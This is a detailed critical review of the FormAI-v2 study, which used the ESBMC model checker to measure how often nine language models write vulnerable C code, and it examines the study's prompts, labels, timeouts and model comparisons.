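# The FormAI-v2 study by Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues on how secure AI-written code is

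## What the study asked and how its programs were produced

FormAI-v2 is a public collection of 331,000 small C programs generated by nine large language models. Norbert Tihanyi, Tamas Bisztray, Mohamed Amine Ferrag, Ridhi Jain and Lucas Cordeiro assembled it in 2024 to measure how often such models write insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security. They also wanted to know how the models compare on this and which errors are most typical. They checked the programs with ESBMC (the Efficient SMT-based Bounded Model Checker), an open-source tool that translates a program into a logical formula and searches it for faults. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) reports that at least 62.07% of the programs were vulnerable, and no model did well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe the models now in use.

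Cordeiro is a professor of computer science at the University of Manchester, where he leads the Systems and Software Security research group. According to his university profile, his fields include software model checking, automated testing and embedded systems, and he spent five years as a software engineer in industry before his academic posts. He is also chief technology officer of VeriBee, a Manchester spinout in software testing and verification (SSVLAB, *Lucas Cordeiro*). He helps develop ESBMC, which was first published in 2009, when it was a research prototype for checking C code in embedded devices (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*).

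The study is the joint work of five authors, led by Tihanyi. Tihanyi, Ferrag and Jain listed the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as their affiliation, and Bisztray listed the University of Oslo. TII funded the research and built two of the nine models, Falcon-180B and Falcon2-11B. That connection is relevant to the findings, although ESBMC, not a human judge, classified programs as vulnerable.

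### Why C programs go wrong

C leaves memory management to the programmer. C programs rely heavily on pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, and the language has no built-in check that an address is valid or that the data will fit there. If a program's request for memory fails, the program receives NULL, an empty address. Using that address without testing it first is a NULL pointer dereference, which usually crashes the program.

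A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess overwrites the adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls the input can sometimes exploit this to run their own code. The standard input function scanf is a frequent cause because it will copy a word of any length into a fixed-size space unless the programmer sets a limit.

A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that value typically produces −2,147,483,648. In *Do Neutral Prompts Produce Insecure Code?*, the first version of the study, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a program that adds two numbers, and the program it wrote contained this error. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard public catalogue of such weaknesses. It lists the NULL pointer dereference, for example, as CWE-476.

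Tihanyi and colleagues use "vulnerable" broadly, for any program in which ESBMC finds at least one property violation, meaning one error at one place in the code. They point out that ESBMC detects software safety problems as well as flaws that an attacker might exploit. A calculator that gives a wrong sum for very large numbers therefore counts as vulnerable, whether or not anyone could exploit the error.

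### From FormAI-v1 to FormAI-v2

The work began with *The FormAI Dataset*, presented in San Francisco in December 2023, for which Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues had a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write 112,000 C programs. Generating them took less than a day on an ordinary laptop and cost about 200 dollars. ESBMC found 57,389 of the programs vulnerable, or 51.24%. That percentage is slightly low because it includes programs ESBMC couldn't process. The share is 54% of the 106,138 it could.

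In April 2024 Cordeiro and his colleagues, now without Mavroeidis, released the preprint *Do Neutral Prompts Produce Insecure Code?* with a collection of 265,000 programs written by eight models. They named three weaknesses of FormAI-v1 that they wanted to fix: it covered only one model, its search for errors was shallow enough to miss some, and it did not analyze how complex the programs were. In the new collection, 63.47% of the programs were vulnerable.

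The December 2024 revision had a new title, *How secure is AI-generated Code*, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* published it in 2025. The collection had grown to 331,000 programs written by nine models. The revision dropped GPT-4, which had contributed only 1,000 programs and cost up to 60 times as much per request as GPT-3.5, and added GPT-4o-mini and Falcon2-11B. The share of vulnerable programs was now 62.07%.

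The rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 51% to more than 60% largely reflects changes in measurement rather than a decline in the models. The share for GPT-3.5-turbo alone rose from 51.24% in the first study to 65.07% in the last. ESBMC now had 500 seconds for each program instead of 30, with no fixed limit on how far it followed a loop. Tihanyi and colleagues had also removed every program shorter than 50 lines. The most common length in FormAI-v1 was 47 lines, so the cut must have removed many programs, and the 78,000 by GPT-3.5-turbo in FormAI-v2 are probably what remained of the original 112,000. Longer programs offer more places for an error, as Tihanyi and colleagues note when they compare models, so the cut alone may account for some of the increase. They do not separate its effect from that of the deeper search.

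### How the programs were made

Every request used the same template with two variable slots. The first held a type of program, which a script drew at random from a list of 200, including a QR code reader, a pixel art generator, a scientific calculator and a Wi-Fi signal strength analyser. The second held one of 100 styles, such as "excited", "relaxed" or "mathematical". A request might begin, "Write a unique C sorting example program in a multi-threaded style." The two lists give 200 × 100 = 20,000 combinations. A model with 78,000 programs in the collection therefore wrote about four programs per combination on average, and the authors relied on the randomness of the models' output to make those programs differ.

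Five fixed instructions followed, each with a practical purpose:

1. Write at least 50 lines. This was to discourage trivial programs, although the models did not always comply.
2. Be creative. The aim was again variety.
3. Do not apologise, and always produce some code. Models of the time sometimes replied that, as an AI, they could not write programs.
4. Make sure that the program compiles and runs without errors. This encouraged the models to write complete programs, including the header files that give access to C's standard functions.
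5. Put the code between markers, so that a script could extract it.

The requests were zero-shot, which means that they contained no worked examples. Nobody corrected the answers afterwards, whether by hand or with another model.

The researchers then compiled each program with the GNU C compiler and discarded any that failed. Programs from GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Falcon-180B compiled more than 90% of the time. Those from models with 7 billion parameters compiled only 55% to 70% of the time, mostly because they left out a header file. The test therefore removed a much larger share of the small models' programs. If a model that omits headers also tends to omit safety checks, the test removed some of its worst programs and made its code look better than it was.

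The only test of quality was whether a program compiled. Cordeiro and colleagues did not check whether programs did what the requests described. They explain that it is hard to define a correct board game "in an artistic style", especially when there are a hundred thousand programs to judge. The study's percentages may therefore include some programs that are useless for their stated purpose.

The models contributed very unequal numbers of programs, partly because their prices differed so much.

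| Model | Developer | April 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Falcon-180B | TII | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Gemma-7B | Google | 47,000 | 47,000 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Google | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | none | 40,000 |
| Llama2-13B | Meta | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Meta | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Falcon2-11B | TII | none | 12,000 |
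| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1,000 | none |
| Total | | 265,000 | 331,000 |

GPT-3.5-turbo and Falcon-180B together supplied 45% of the programs in the final collection. The overall figure of 62.07% therefore depends heavily on those two models and does not weight all models equally.

For the December revision, the authors also looked for near-duplicates, programs that differ only slightly. They removed 20,469, about 6% of the total, which left 310,531 files. The rate ranged from 0.3% for Falcon2-11B to 21.7% for Gemma-7B, which accounted for about half of the removals. The changing types and styles evidently kept near-duplicates rare for some models, but not for Gemma-7B.

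### How neutral and how ordinary is the prompt?

The prompt asks for neither secure nor insecure code, and its only instruction close to a demand for quality is that the program should run without errors. Other parts of the wording may still make the code less secure. The template calls for an "example program", and example code in textbooks and tutorials often leaves out checks that a finished product would need. A model that has learned from such material could well imitate it. The instruction to be creative, and a style such as "thriller", may also lead the model to handle input less carefully. These effects are conjecture, because the authors did not compare their template with a plainer one. They list the effect of tasks and styles on vulnerable code among the questions for future research.

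Cordeiro and his colleagues worded the requests oddly to get more varied programs. Repeatedly asking a model for a C program, with no further detail, mostly produces programs that add two numbers or manipulate a piece of text, which would show little of the range of errors that models make. The researchers observed that changing the style made answers to the same task more varied, even when the combination of type and style made little sense. This is a fair reason, and the odd wording matters less for comparing the nine models, since all received requests from the same template, than for estimating what share of the AI-written code in actual use is vulnerable.

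The April preprint includes a small test of whether prompting for security would have changed the result, using a program that adds two numbers. When the researchers told GPT-4 to be careful and avoid vulnerabilities, it only added a check for input that is not a number. Specifically mentioning integer overflow in the request did not fix the overflow either. The test covered only one model and one program, but it suggests that leaving security out of the prompts was not the only cause of the vulnerabilities.

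The programs are less typical of professional work than the prompt is. Each stands alone, and they averaged roughly 80 lines in the first two versions of the collection. Tihanyi and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was realistic, because models could not produce a large application from one request and developers mainly used them for small programs and snippets. They cited a Stanford study whose tasks included writing two Python functions to encrypt and decrypt a string. Small independent programs were also easier for ESBMC to check in a reasonable time.

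The argument was sound for 2023, but it does not cover work inside an existing codebase, where new code has to fit the functions, data structures and conventions already there. The surrounding project may catch bad input before it reaches the new code, or it may create errors that could not occur in a standalone program. *A.S.E* (2025), a later security benchmark, argues that existing tests often had little relevance to real AI-assisted programming, and it is built around whole repositories for that reason.

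The authors' own evidence that the programs resemble human code is a count of keywords, the 32 reserved words of C such as "if", "return" and "int". They compared the frequencies with those in BigVul, a collection of functions from real open-source projects, and in the December revision Tihanyi and colleagues describe the two distributions as closely matching. They attribute the likeness to the human-written projects on which the models trained. The counts for FormAI-v1 give a less comfortable picture:

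| Keyword | FormAI-v1, per million lines | BigVul, per million lines |
|---|---|---|
| int | 101,372 | 29,693 |
| if | 50,647 | 101,101 |
| return | 33,599 | 53,284 |
| const | 1,902 | 20,807 |
| static | 187 | 10,478 |
| goto | 34 | 10,302 |

The order of the common keywords is roughly similar, but the human code uses "if" twice as often and "goto" about 300 times as often. C programmers use "if" to test whether a request for memory succeeded, and experienced ones often use "goto" to jump to the lines that release memory after a failure. Such a gap would be expected if the models skipped these checks. But it could also arise because BigVul consists of single functions from large projects, while FormAI programs are complete and have to declare all their own variables, which would account for many of their extra uses of "int". The keyword counts don't show which explanation is right, and they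 are weak evidence that the programs resemble code written by people.

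## How ESBMC decides that a program is vulnerable

There were too many programs to label by hand (310,531), so Tihanyi and colleagues relied on ESBMC to classify all of them. ESBMC treats whatever the user might type as an unknown and works out whether any value would lead to an error, instead of running the program on sample inputs as an ordinary test would.

### From source code to a formula

ESBMC first turns the source code into a control-flow graph, in which each node is an assignment or a condition and the edges show where the program can go next. It then rewrites the code so that each variable receives a value only once. For example, x = x + 1, which is false as an equation, becomes x₂ = x₁ + 1. The result describes the program as a set of states and the steps between them. Each state is the current place in the program and the values of all its variables.

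From this description ESBMC builds a formula for runs of up to k steps:

BMC(k) = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ ¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". I(s₀) requires that s₀ is a state in which the program can start. T(s₀, s₁) requires that the program can move from s₀ to s₁ in one step, so the chain of T terms describes a possible run. The property under test is φ, for example "this sum fits into a 32-bit integer", and ¬φ(s₁) means that state s₁ violates it. The whole formula describes a run that starts properly, obeys the program's own instructions and breaks the property somewhere along the way. (The version that Tihanyi and colleagues print starts counting at s₁, which leaves the initial state unconnected to the rest. This looks like a slip, since their definition of a counterexample starts at s₀.)

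ESBMC passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can handle arithmetic as well as plain logic. For a program that adds two numbers, the solver might return 2,147,483,647 and 1, whose sum overflows a 32-bit signed integer. Such a solution is called a counterexample, and ESBMC uses it to reconstruct the run state by state up to the error. If no solution exists, no run of k steps or fewer violates the property, though a longer run still might.

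Each program ends in one of four categories:

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Verification failed | ESBMC found at least one violation | 62.07% |
| Verification unknown | Time ran out before ESBMC found a violation or finished | 26.99% |
| Verification successful | ESBMC finished and found none of the errors it checks for | 8.27% |
| Error | ESBMC could not process the file | 2.67% |

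Tihanyi and colleagues call the figure in the first row a lower bound because some of the unknown programs would probably fail if ESBMC had more time.

### Loops and k-induction

Because a formula has a fixed length but a loop may run any number of times, ESBMC "unwinds" each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. FormAI-v1 used one copy. If a program reserves space for ten numbers and a loop writes eleven, the error occurs on the eleventh pass, so a checker that follows the loop for only one pass reports success.

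For FormAI-v2 Tihanyi and colleagues set no limit on the number of passes and used k-induction, where k now counts the copies of each loop. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, in *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants*, a paper that Cordeiro co-wrote, divide the method into three checks:

- The base case looks for a counterexample within k passes. If it finds one, the program has a bug.
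- The forward condition asks whether k passes cover everything the loops can do. If they do, and the base case found nothing, the program is free of the error.
- The inductive step assumes that the property has held for k passes and asks whether it must also hold after the next. If it must, and the base case found nothing, the property holds for any number of passes.

When none of the checks settles the matter, ESBMC increases k and tries again.

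An example from ESBMC's *Usage* page shows why the inductive step can help. A loop subtracts 1 from x, an integer that cannot be negative, while x is greater than 0. An assertion after the loop then checks that x equals 0. The starting value is unknown and may exceed four billion, so unwinding every pass is impractical. With a limit of three passes, ESBMC reports only that the loop has not finished. But the assertion is easy to prove without counting passes, because the loop stops only when x is no longer greater than 0, and since x cannot be negative, it must then be 0.

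Before labelling the whole collection, Tihanyi and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings on 1,000 programs. These are some of the results, with the final settings in the last row:

| Treatment of loops | Time limit | Vulnerable | Successful | Unknown or error | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes | 1 s | 79 | 224 | 697 | 158 |
| One pass | 100 s | 421 | 536 | 43 | 1,465 |
| k-induction | 1 s | 336 | 474 | 190 | 941 |
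| k-induction | 30 s | 448 | 494 | 58 | 1,513 |
| k-induction | 100 s | 468 | 486 | 46 | 1,583 |
| k-induction | 300 s | 491 | 471 | 38 | 1,678 |
| k-induction, final settings | 500 s | 519 | 416 | 65 | 2,116 |

With 100 seconds for each program, removing the one-pass limit raised the number of programs found vulnerable from 421 to 468. Giving the one-pass check ten times as long raised it only to 428, so the check missed most of those errors because of the limit on loops, not a shortage of time. Induction contributed little on this sample. At 30 seconds, adding one pass after another without the inductive step produced the same 448 vulnerable and 494 successful programs. But following loops further takes time, and a deep search with a short time limit is the worst choice, as the first row shows.

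The researchers limited each program's check to 500 seconds because they ran 192 checks at once on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory. Longer runs would have exhausted the memory. Even if every program had used the full 500 seconds, the job would have taken about ten days.

The final command also included checks for arithmetic overflows and memory leaks, which older ESBMC documentation lists as off by default. Those checks may explain much of the last increase in the table. Raising the time limit from 100 to 300 seconds added 95 violations, whereas the final settings, which allowed another 200 seconds, added 438. Tihanyi and colleagues do not say whether the earlier trial runs included the extra checks.

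The researchers describe the 1,000 programs in the trial as a random sample of the dataset, yet 41.6% of them passed at the final settings, compared with 8.27% of the full collection. Another 51.9% were found vulnerable, ten percentage points lower than in the full collection. Chance cannot account for differences this large, and the researchers don't explain them. The sample may have come from an earlier version of the collection, since its share of vulnerable programs is close to the figure for FormAI-v1. The comparison between settings is still informative because every setting was tested on the same programs, but the sample is a poor guide to the results for the full collection.

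### The program that adds two numbers

In GPT-4's program for adding two numbers, ESBMC 7.5 reported three violations: an integer overflow in the addition and a buffer overflow at each of the two scanf calls that read the numbers.

The integer overflow is real, since nothing in the program stops a user from entering numbers that are too large. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to avoid it, the model added a check. They present the result as a failure, but the check they print is the standard one for this error. For two positive numbers a and b, the sum is too large exactly when a is greater than 2,147,483,647 − b, and a program can make that comparison without overflowing. A matching check covers negative numbers. These checks prevent the overflow if they come before the addition and the program skips the addition when they detect a problem. If the program adds first, the checks come too late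 to prevent the overflow. The printed excerpt does not show where the addition is, so it does not establish that GPT-4 failed.

The two buffer overflows are more doubtful, and they matter beyond this example. GPT-4 wrote one version after being told to avoid vulnerabilities, and its printed code reads a number with "%d", which tells scanf to expect a whole number. Tihanyi and colleagues still count both scanf overflows as unresolved.

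### What the two most common labels mean

ESBMC found 765,366 violations in the collection. NULL pointer dereferences account for 37.83% of them and buffer overflows on scanf for 27.99%, so how to interpret the study's results depends largely on what these two labels cover.

Reading a word with scanf's "%s" instruction can overflow a buffer. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tools that look for vulnerabilities, includes a typical case in which a program reserves 12 characters for a username and reads it with "%s". With "%d", scanf converts the digits into one integer and stores it in a space of fixed size, however many digits the user types. If the variable is an ordinary int, as "%d" requires, no buffer overflow can occur. The Clang compiler's warning for this error is based on comparing the maximum length of a word with the size of the block that will receive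 it, as the test cases in LLVM's *warn-fortify-scanf.c* show.

Reading numbers with scanf is still bad practice. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, advises against it because the function handles invalid values poorly. In a mailing-list discussion, Jones (2020, *RFC*) quotes the programmer Rich Felker, who points out that a number too large for its variable leads to undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard no longer guarantees what the program will do. Unlike a buffer overflow, this defect gives an attacker no obvious way to overwrite memory with chosen text.

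Tihanyi and colleagues do not report how many of the 214,255 scanf violations involve numbers rather than text. Small programs with menus and calculations often read numbers, so the share involving numbers could be large. Some programs may count as vulnerable only because they contain a "%d". This is the most serious doubt about the labels, since the claim that "at least" 62.07% of the programs are vulnerable assumes that the programs that failed verification are in fact vulnerable.

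The NULL pointer label is better supported. C programs request memory with the function malloc. According to ESBMC's *Memory Model and Pointer Safety*, the tool by default considers the possibility that any such request fails, and it flags code that uses the result without a check. The --force-malloc-success option turns this off, but the study's command did not include it. An unchecked malloc therefore gets the label only if the program can use the address it returned.

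ESBMC's usage page gives a short counterexample of this type, for a program that requests two blocks of memory. In the run that ESBMC constructs, the first request succeeds and the second returns NULL. The program then writes to the second address, and ESBMC reports "dereference failure: NULL pointer" at that line. Because ESBMC was set to report every violation in the study, not just the first, one missing check may lead to several reported violations if the program uses the same address in several places.

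Whether such a program fails also depends on the settings the user chooses. The *Property checking* documentation for CBMC, the older model checker from which ESBMC's developers created their own in 2008, includes a two-line program that requests memory and writes to it. The program passes under one command and fails under another that allows malloc to return NULL. According to Debian's manual page, the stricter assumption has been CBMC's default since version 6.0, so ESBMC's setting is normal. But with this setting, the most common vulnerability in the study includes errors that appear only when a request for memory fails, which seldom happens to a small program on an ordinary machine.

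A counterexample shows that some input or circumstance leads to an error. To exploit the error, an attacker must also be able to bring about that input or circumstance and gain something they want from the error. The username program meets both conditions if it accepts input from strangers. With an unchecked malloc, the attacker would have to exhaust the memory and would usually only cause a crash, which may matter on a server but hardly matters in a pixel art generator. ESBMC gives the same verdict for the username program and the unchecked malloc.

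### How far to trust the verdicts

Tihanyi and colleagues say they chose ESBMC for its performance in SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition. In 2023 it solved more tasks than any other tool when limited to 10 to 30 seconds per program. They also knew the tool well. Cordeiro is one of its developers, and he and Tihanyi both co-wrote the paper on version 7.4, according to ESBMC's website. The competition results are useful evidence from outside the group, and ESBMC also placed second in the ReachSafety category in 2025 and 2026. However, that category tests whether a program can reach a marked error, so it does not check whether the scanf label is correct.

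The researchers became more cautious about accuracy as they revised the paper. In the abstract of the April 2024 preprint, they wrote that the technique "eliminates false positives by delivering a counterexample". By December they claimed only that it "can help minimize" false positives and false negatives. The later wording is better. A model checker has to produce a run that ends in the error, which in theory rules out false alarms. But the run takes place in the tool's model of C and its standard functions, so a mistake in that model can produce a false counterexample. ESBMC's developers acknowledge on their website that counterexamples "may be spurious if models are abstracted".

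While working with the programs, Tihanyi and colleagues found 17 bugs in ESBMC, including errors in its overflow checks for unsigned numbers and in its implementation of k-induction. The developers had fixed 13 of them by the December revision. Tihanyi and colleagues do not estimate how many labels the bugs affected.

CASTLE measures ESBMC's accuracy directly, but it is not independent, because Cordeiro, Tihanyi, Bisztray and Ferrag are among its authors. Security experts wrote 250 short C programs for it, 150 with exactly one vulnerability and 100 with none. The programs covered 25 types of weakness and averaged 42 lines. Dubniczky and colleagues tested ESBMC 7.8.1, a later version than the one in the two-number example, and gave it 60 seconds per program without k-induction. It found 53 of the 150 vulnerabilities. It also raised 32 false alarms, some of which the researchers reported to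 its developers as bugs. It still scored highest of the 15 conventional analysis tools in the test.

ESBMC passed 91 of CASTLE's 100 clean programs, a false alarm rate of 9%. That rate would barely change the result for FormAI-v2. ESBMC cleared 8.27% of that collection, and if those were 91% of the truly clean programs it could judge, the other 9% would be less than 1% of the collection. This estimate assumes that ESBMC raises false alarms at a similar rate on both sets of programs. But the FormAI programs are about twice as long, which leaves more room for false alarms, and if many of them read numbers with "%d", the rate from CASTLE's hand-written examples may be far too low.

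The 97 misses are largely due to the limited range of errors that ESBMC checks for. In the study, it checks for 33 kinds, nearly all of them in the handling of memory and numbers. It does not detect SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, because that would require a mathematical model of how the database interprets the text. It also misses weak cryptography and design flaws. CASTLE includes several such weaknesses, and every tool that relies on model checking loses points on them. ESBMC would classify a FormAI program with its administrator's password written into the source code as "successful" if its pointers and arithmetic were sound.

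## What the comparison of nine models found

ESBMC found 765,366 violations in 192,757 of the 310,531 programs (62.07%). It verified only 25,674 (8.27%) as clean, and most of the rest timed out. The programs with violations had an average of 3.97 each, which Tihanyi and colleagues describe as the average for all programs. The average across all programs is about 2.5, or one violation for every 35 lines of code.

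The study has no matching figure for human programmers. In a table of datasets, Dubniczky and colleagues list the 62.07% alongside 7.02% for DiverseVul, a collection of functions from real projects, but the two numbers measure different things. DiverseVul's labels are based on fixes developers later made, so an unchecked request for memory that nobody fixed counts as safe there but can count as a vulnerability in FormAI-v2.

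These are the results by model, starting with the highest failure rate:

| Model | Programs | Failed | Clean | Timed out | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 36,787 | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% | 67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76,168 | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% | 97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 38,695 | 63.91% | 9.49% | 24.13% | 99 |
| Falcon2-11B | 11,946 | 63.16% | 10.28% | 24.56% | 78 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,934 | 62.08% | 8.36% | 25.88% | 75 |
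| Falcon-180B | 68,463 | 62.07% | 6.48% | 28.67% | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38,921 | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% | 104 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 11,838 | 52.71% | 15.48% | 29.52% | 83 |
| Llama2-13B | 17,779 | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% | 76 |

Chance explains little of the gap of nearly 16 percentage points between Gemma-7B and Llama2-13B. Even for Mistral-7B, which has the fewest programs, the margin of sampling error is only about one point either way. The unequal sample sizes therefore hardly affect the comparison or the overall share of failed programs, which would be 60.5% if every model counted equally.

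Changes to the collection itself affected the failure rates more. Gemma-7B's rate was 69.29% in the April 2024 preprint, before near-duplicates were removed. Llama2-13B's was 47.50% when the collection included 5,000 of its programs instead of 20,000. Because a single model's rate can shift by two to four points, the order of the four models between 62.07% and 63.91% means very little.

### Length and complexity

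Gemma-7B had the highest failure rate even though it wrote the shortest programs, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest and had the third-lowest rate. Longer programs offer more places for an error, so allowing for length would widen the gap between these two models.

Tihanyi and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A function without branches has one path, and each "if" or loop adds another. The averages range from 3.40 for GPT-4o-mini to 6.34 for Falcon2-11B. In April the researchers noticed a slight correlation between high complexity and vulnerable code. The correlation in the December figures is about 0.5, but with only nine models that could easily be chance.

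GPT-4o-mini has the longest programs, the lowest measured complexity and the most timeouts. The researchers take the timeouts as a sign that its programs are more complex than the measure shows. Another possibility is that its loops repeat more times. A loop adds one path whether it repeats ten times or a million, but the number of repetitions can greatly affect how long ESBMC takes.

### The errors each model made

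NULL pointer dereferences and buffer overflows on scanf together make up about two thirds of all violations. Invalid pointers, which are addresses that do not lead to memory the program may use, are next at 9.65%. When errors are grouped by type, arithmetic overflows rank third, behind pointer errors and buffer overflows. The researchers matched the errors by hand to 42 entries in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. Six of those entries were on MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

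Every model produced all of the main types of violation, but the proportions varied considerably. Scanf accounted for 42.6% of GPT-4o-mini's violations, and NULL pointers for 60.5% of Gemma-7B's. Falcon2-11B was closer to the average, with 40.7% for NULL pointers and 20.9% for scanf. In the April collection, Gemini Pro had a profile like Gemma-7B's, with 57.3% for NULL pointers and only 11.0% for scanf, and Llama2-13B's share for scanf was below 10%. Mistral-7B's errors were more evenly divided, at 33.2% and 27.2%.

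These profiles affect the comparison because the scanf label is the more doubtful of the two. If ESBMC often reports a buffer overflow where a program only reads a number, correcting the labels would improve GPT-4o-mini's results more than those of Gemma-7B or Llama2-13B. It is unknown how much the failure rates would change, because a program with a false scanf report may have a genuine error elsewhere.

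### Why the authors name no winner

Tihanyi and colleagues rank the models on four measures, and a different model does best on each. Llama2-13B has the lowest share of programs that failed, CodeLlama-13B has the highest share verified clean, Mistral-7B has the fewest violations per file (3.07, counting only files that failed), and GPT-4o-mini has the fewest violations per line.

The researchers conclude that there is "no clear winner". They note that Mistral-7B writes short programs, which leaves less room for errors, and that the two Llama models' many timeouts may hide more errors. They also ask whether the clean programs are better written or just take no input from the user, so scanf could not cause a problem. They suggest that violations per line "might be the fairest" measure because it accounts for program length.

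The ranking table in the final paper is less reliable than the other tables. It omits Falcon2-11B, and its figures for violations per file and per line are identical to those in the April preprint, although the collection had changed since then. The row for GPT-4o-mini repeats the preprint's figures for GPT-4, which the revision had dropped. It lists 0.0165 violations per line, 3.40 per file and third place for clean programs, but GPT-4o-mini actually has the lowest share of clean programs among the nine models.

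Calculated from the other tables, GPT-4o-mini's rate is about 0.019 violations per line, still the lowest, and Falcon2-11B's is about 0.034. Falcon2-11B's rate would be the second highest, after Gemma-7B's 0.044, if April's figures for the other models still roughly hold.

### What the timeouts could hide

ESBMC timed out on more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's programs but only a sixth of Gemma-7B's. Those programs may be safe or vulnerable. If ESBMC's verdicts are correct, a model's true share of vulnerable programs could lie anywhere between its failed share and the sum of its failed and timed-out shares. The last column below shows the failure rate among only the programs that ESBMC decided.

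| Model | Possible range | Failed, among decided programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% to 83.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% to 91.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% to 88.0% | 87.1% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% to 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% to 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% to 90.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% to 93.9% | 93.1% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% to 82.2% | 77.3% |
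| Llama2-13B | 51.3% to 83.1% | 80.6% |

All nine ranges include everything from 67.0% to 82.2%, so the uncertainty from timeouts alone is large enough that the models could be equally bad. GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest failure rate, but it is the worst of the nine when only decided programs are counted. Those programs are not a random selection, because ESBMC can fail a program with one counterexample but needs a complete proof to clear it, so long, safe programs may be especially likely to time out.

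A more moderate assumption is that the same fraction p of timed-out programs is vulnerable for every model. Gemma-7B and GPT-4o-mini are then level when

67.01 + 16.30p = 57.14 + 36.77p,

which gives p ≈ 0.48. If more than about half of the timed-out programs are vulnerable, GPT-4o-mini has the higher rate.

The trial of ESBMC's settings on 1,000 programs suggests that the fraction may well be higher than that. When the researchers raised the time limit from 1 second to 30, ESBMC decided 132 more programs, and 112 of those verdicts (85%) were failures. Programs still undecided after 500 seconds may differ, but if 85% of them are also vulnerable, the rates are about 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 81% for Gemma-7B.

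The two Llama models rank ahead of the other seven for every value of p, although Llama2-13B's lead over Gemma-7B almost vanishes if every timed-out program is vulnerable. The Llama models' advantage is the firmest result in the comparison, but it depends on the assumption that timeouts hide errors equally often for every model.

### Is 62% a lower bound?

More computing time could only raise the 62.07% figure, but removing programs wrongly labelled vulnerable would lower it. On the CASTLE benchmark, only 53 of ESBMC's 85 reports were correct. CBMC raised no false alarms on the same programs, but it found only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

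That accuracy rate does not apply directly to FormAI-v2, where a failed program has about four reported violations on average and one genuine error is enough to make the label correct. The overall share of vulnerable programs would fall below half if 20% of the failed programs contained no genuine error. The researchers also state that every model produced vulnerable code at least half of the time. For Llama2-13B, this would be false if only 2.6% of its failed programs were mislabeled, unless enough of its timed-out programs were vulnerable to offset them.

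### Skill and security

In the April abstract, Tihanyi and colleagues called the differences between the models "minor". In the final paper, they argue that models vary widely in their ability to solve programming tasks but that this "is not mirrored in their susceptibility to produce vulnerabilities". Some results fit this well. For example, Llama2-13B is much worse at programming than GPT-4o-mini, yet fewer of its programs failed.

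Other results fit less well. The preprint cites HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as evidence of progress in skill. GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 48%. In the April collection, 50.80% of GPT-4's programs failed, compared with 64.25% of GPT-3.5's. That 13-point gap is not much smaller than the 19-point gap on HumanEval. However, GPT-4 contributed only 1,000 programs, and more than a third of them timed out.

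The models also differ more on some measures than on others. The highest failure rate is 1.3 times the lowest, but Gemma-7B has more than twice as many violations per line as GPT-4o-mini. Much of this gap doesn't show up in the failure rate because a program with one missing check counts the same as a program with ten.

To test the claim properly, the researchers would need to measure the models' skill on the same programs, but they checked only that the programs compiled. A model could lower its failure rate by writing code that does less, and the researchers would detect this only if the code was also noticeably shorter or less complex.

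In a 2026 survey of ESBMC, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues describe the results differently, writing that the FormAI work found defects at rates that "vary substantially across models and prompt strategies". They give no figures, and FormAI-v2 cannot support the claim about prompts because every model received the same template. The models' failure rates ranged from 51% to 67%, so either description of the variation between models is defensible. The results show that none of the nine could be relied on to write C that passes ESBMC, and that greater skill did not guarantee a lower failure rate.

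TII, which funded the work, had a commercial interest in how its two Falcon models performed, though the authors declared no competing interests. Neither model came out ahead. Falcon-180B's failure rate equals the overall figure and its clean share is the second lowest, while Falcon2-11B has the fourth-highest failure rate. The ranking table omits Falcon2-11B, which would have placed poorly for violations per line. This is more likely due to an incomplete update than favouritism, because the table largely repeats figures from April, before Falcon2-11B was added to the collection.

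## The advice on coding assistants and what later studies found

Tihanyi and colleagues accept that language models can be useful for simple tasks and scripting. But they write that putting generated code into production software, which customers or staff rely on, "without oversight from experienced software engineers is irresponsible and should be avoided". They also want developers to run code analysis tools before deployment and model makers to train models to handle memory better.

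This advice doesn't depend on the exact failure rate. Even if only a tenth of the programs had a serious flaw, a developer would still have to check all of them to find out which. But the study measured how often ESBMC reports an error, not how often an experienced engineer notices one, so it is better evidence for checking the code in some way than for any particular method.

### Asking for secure code

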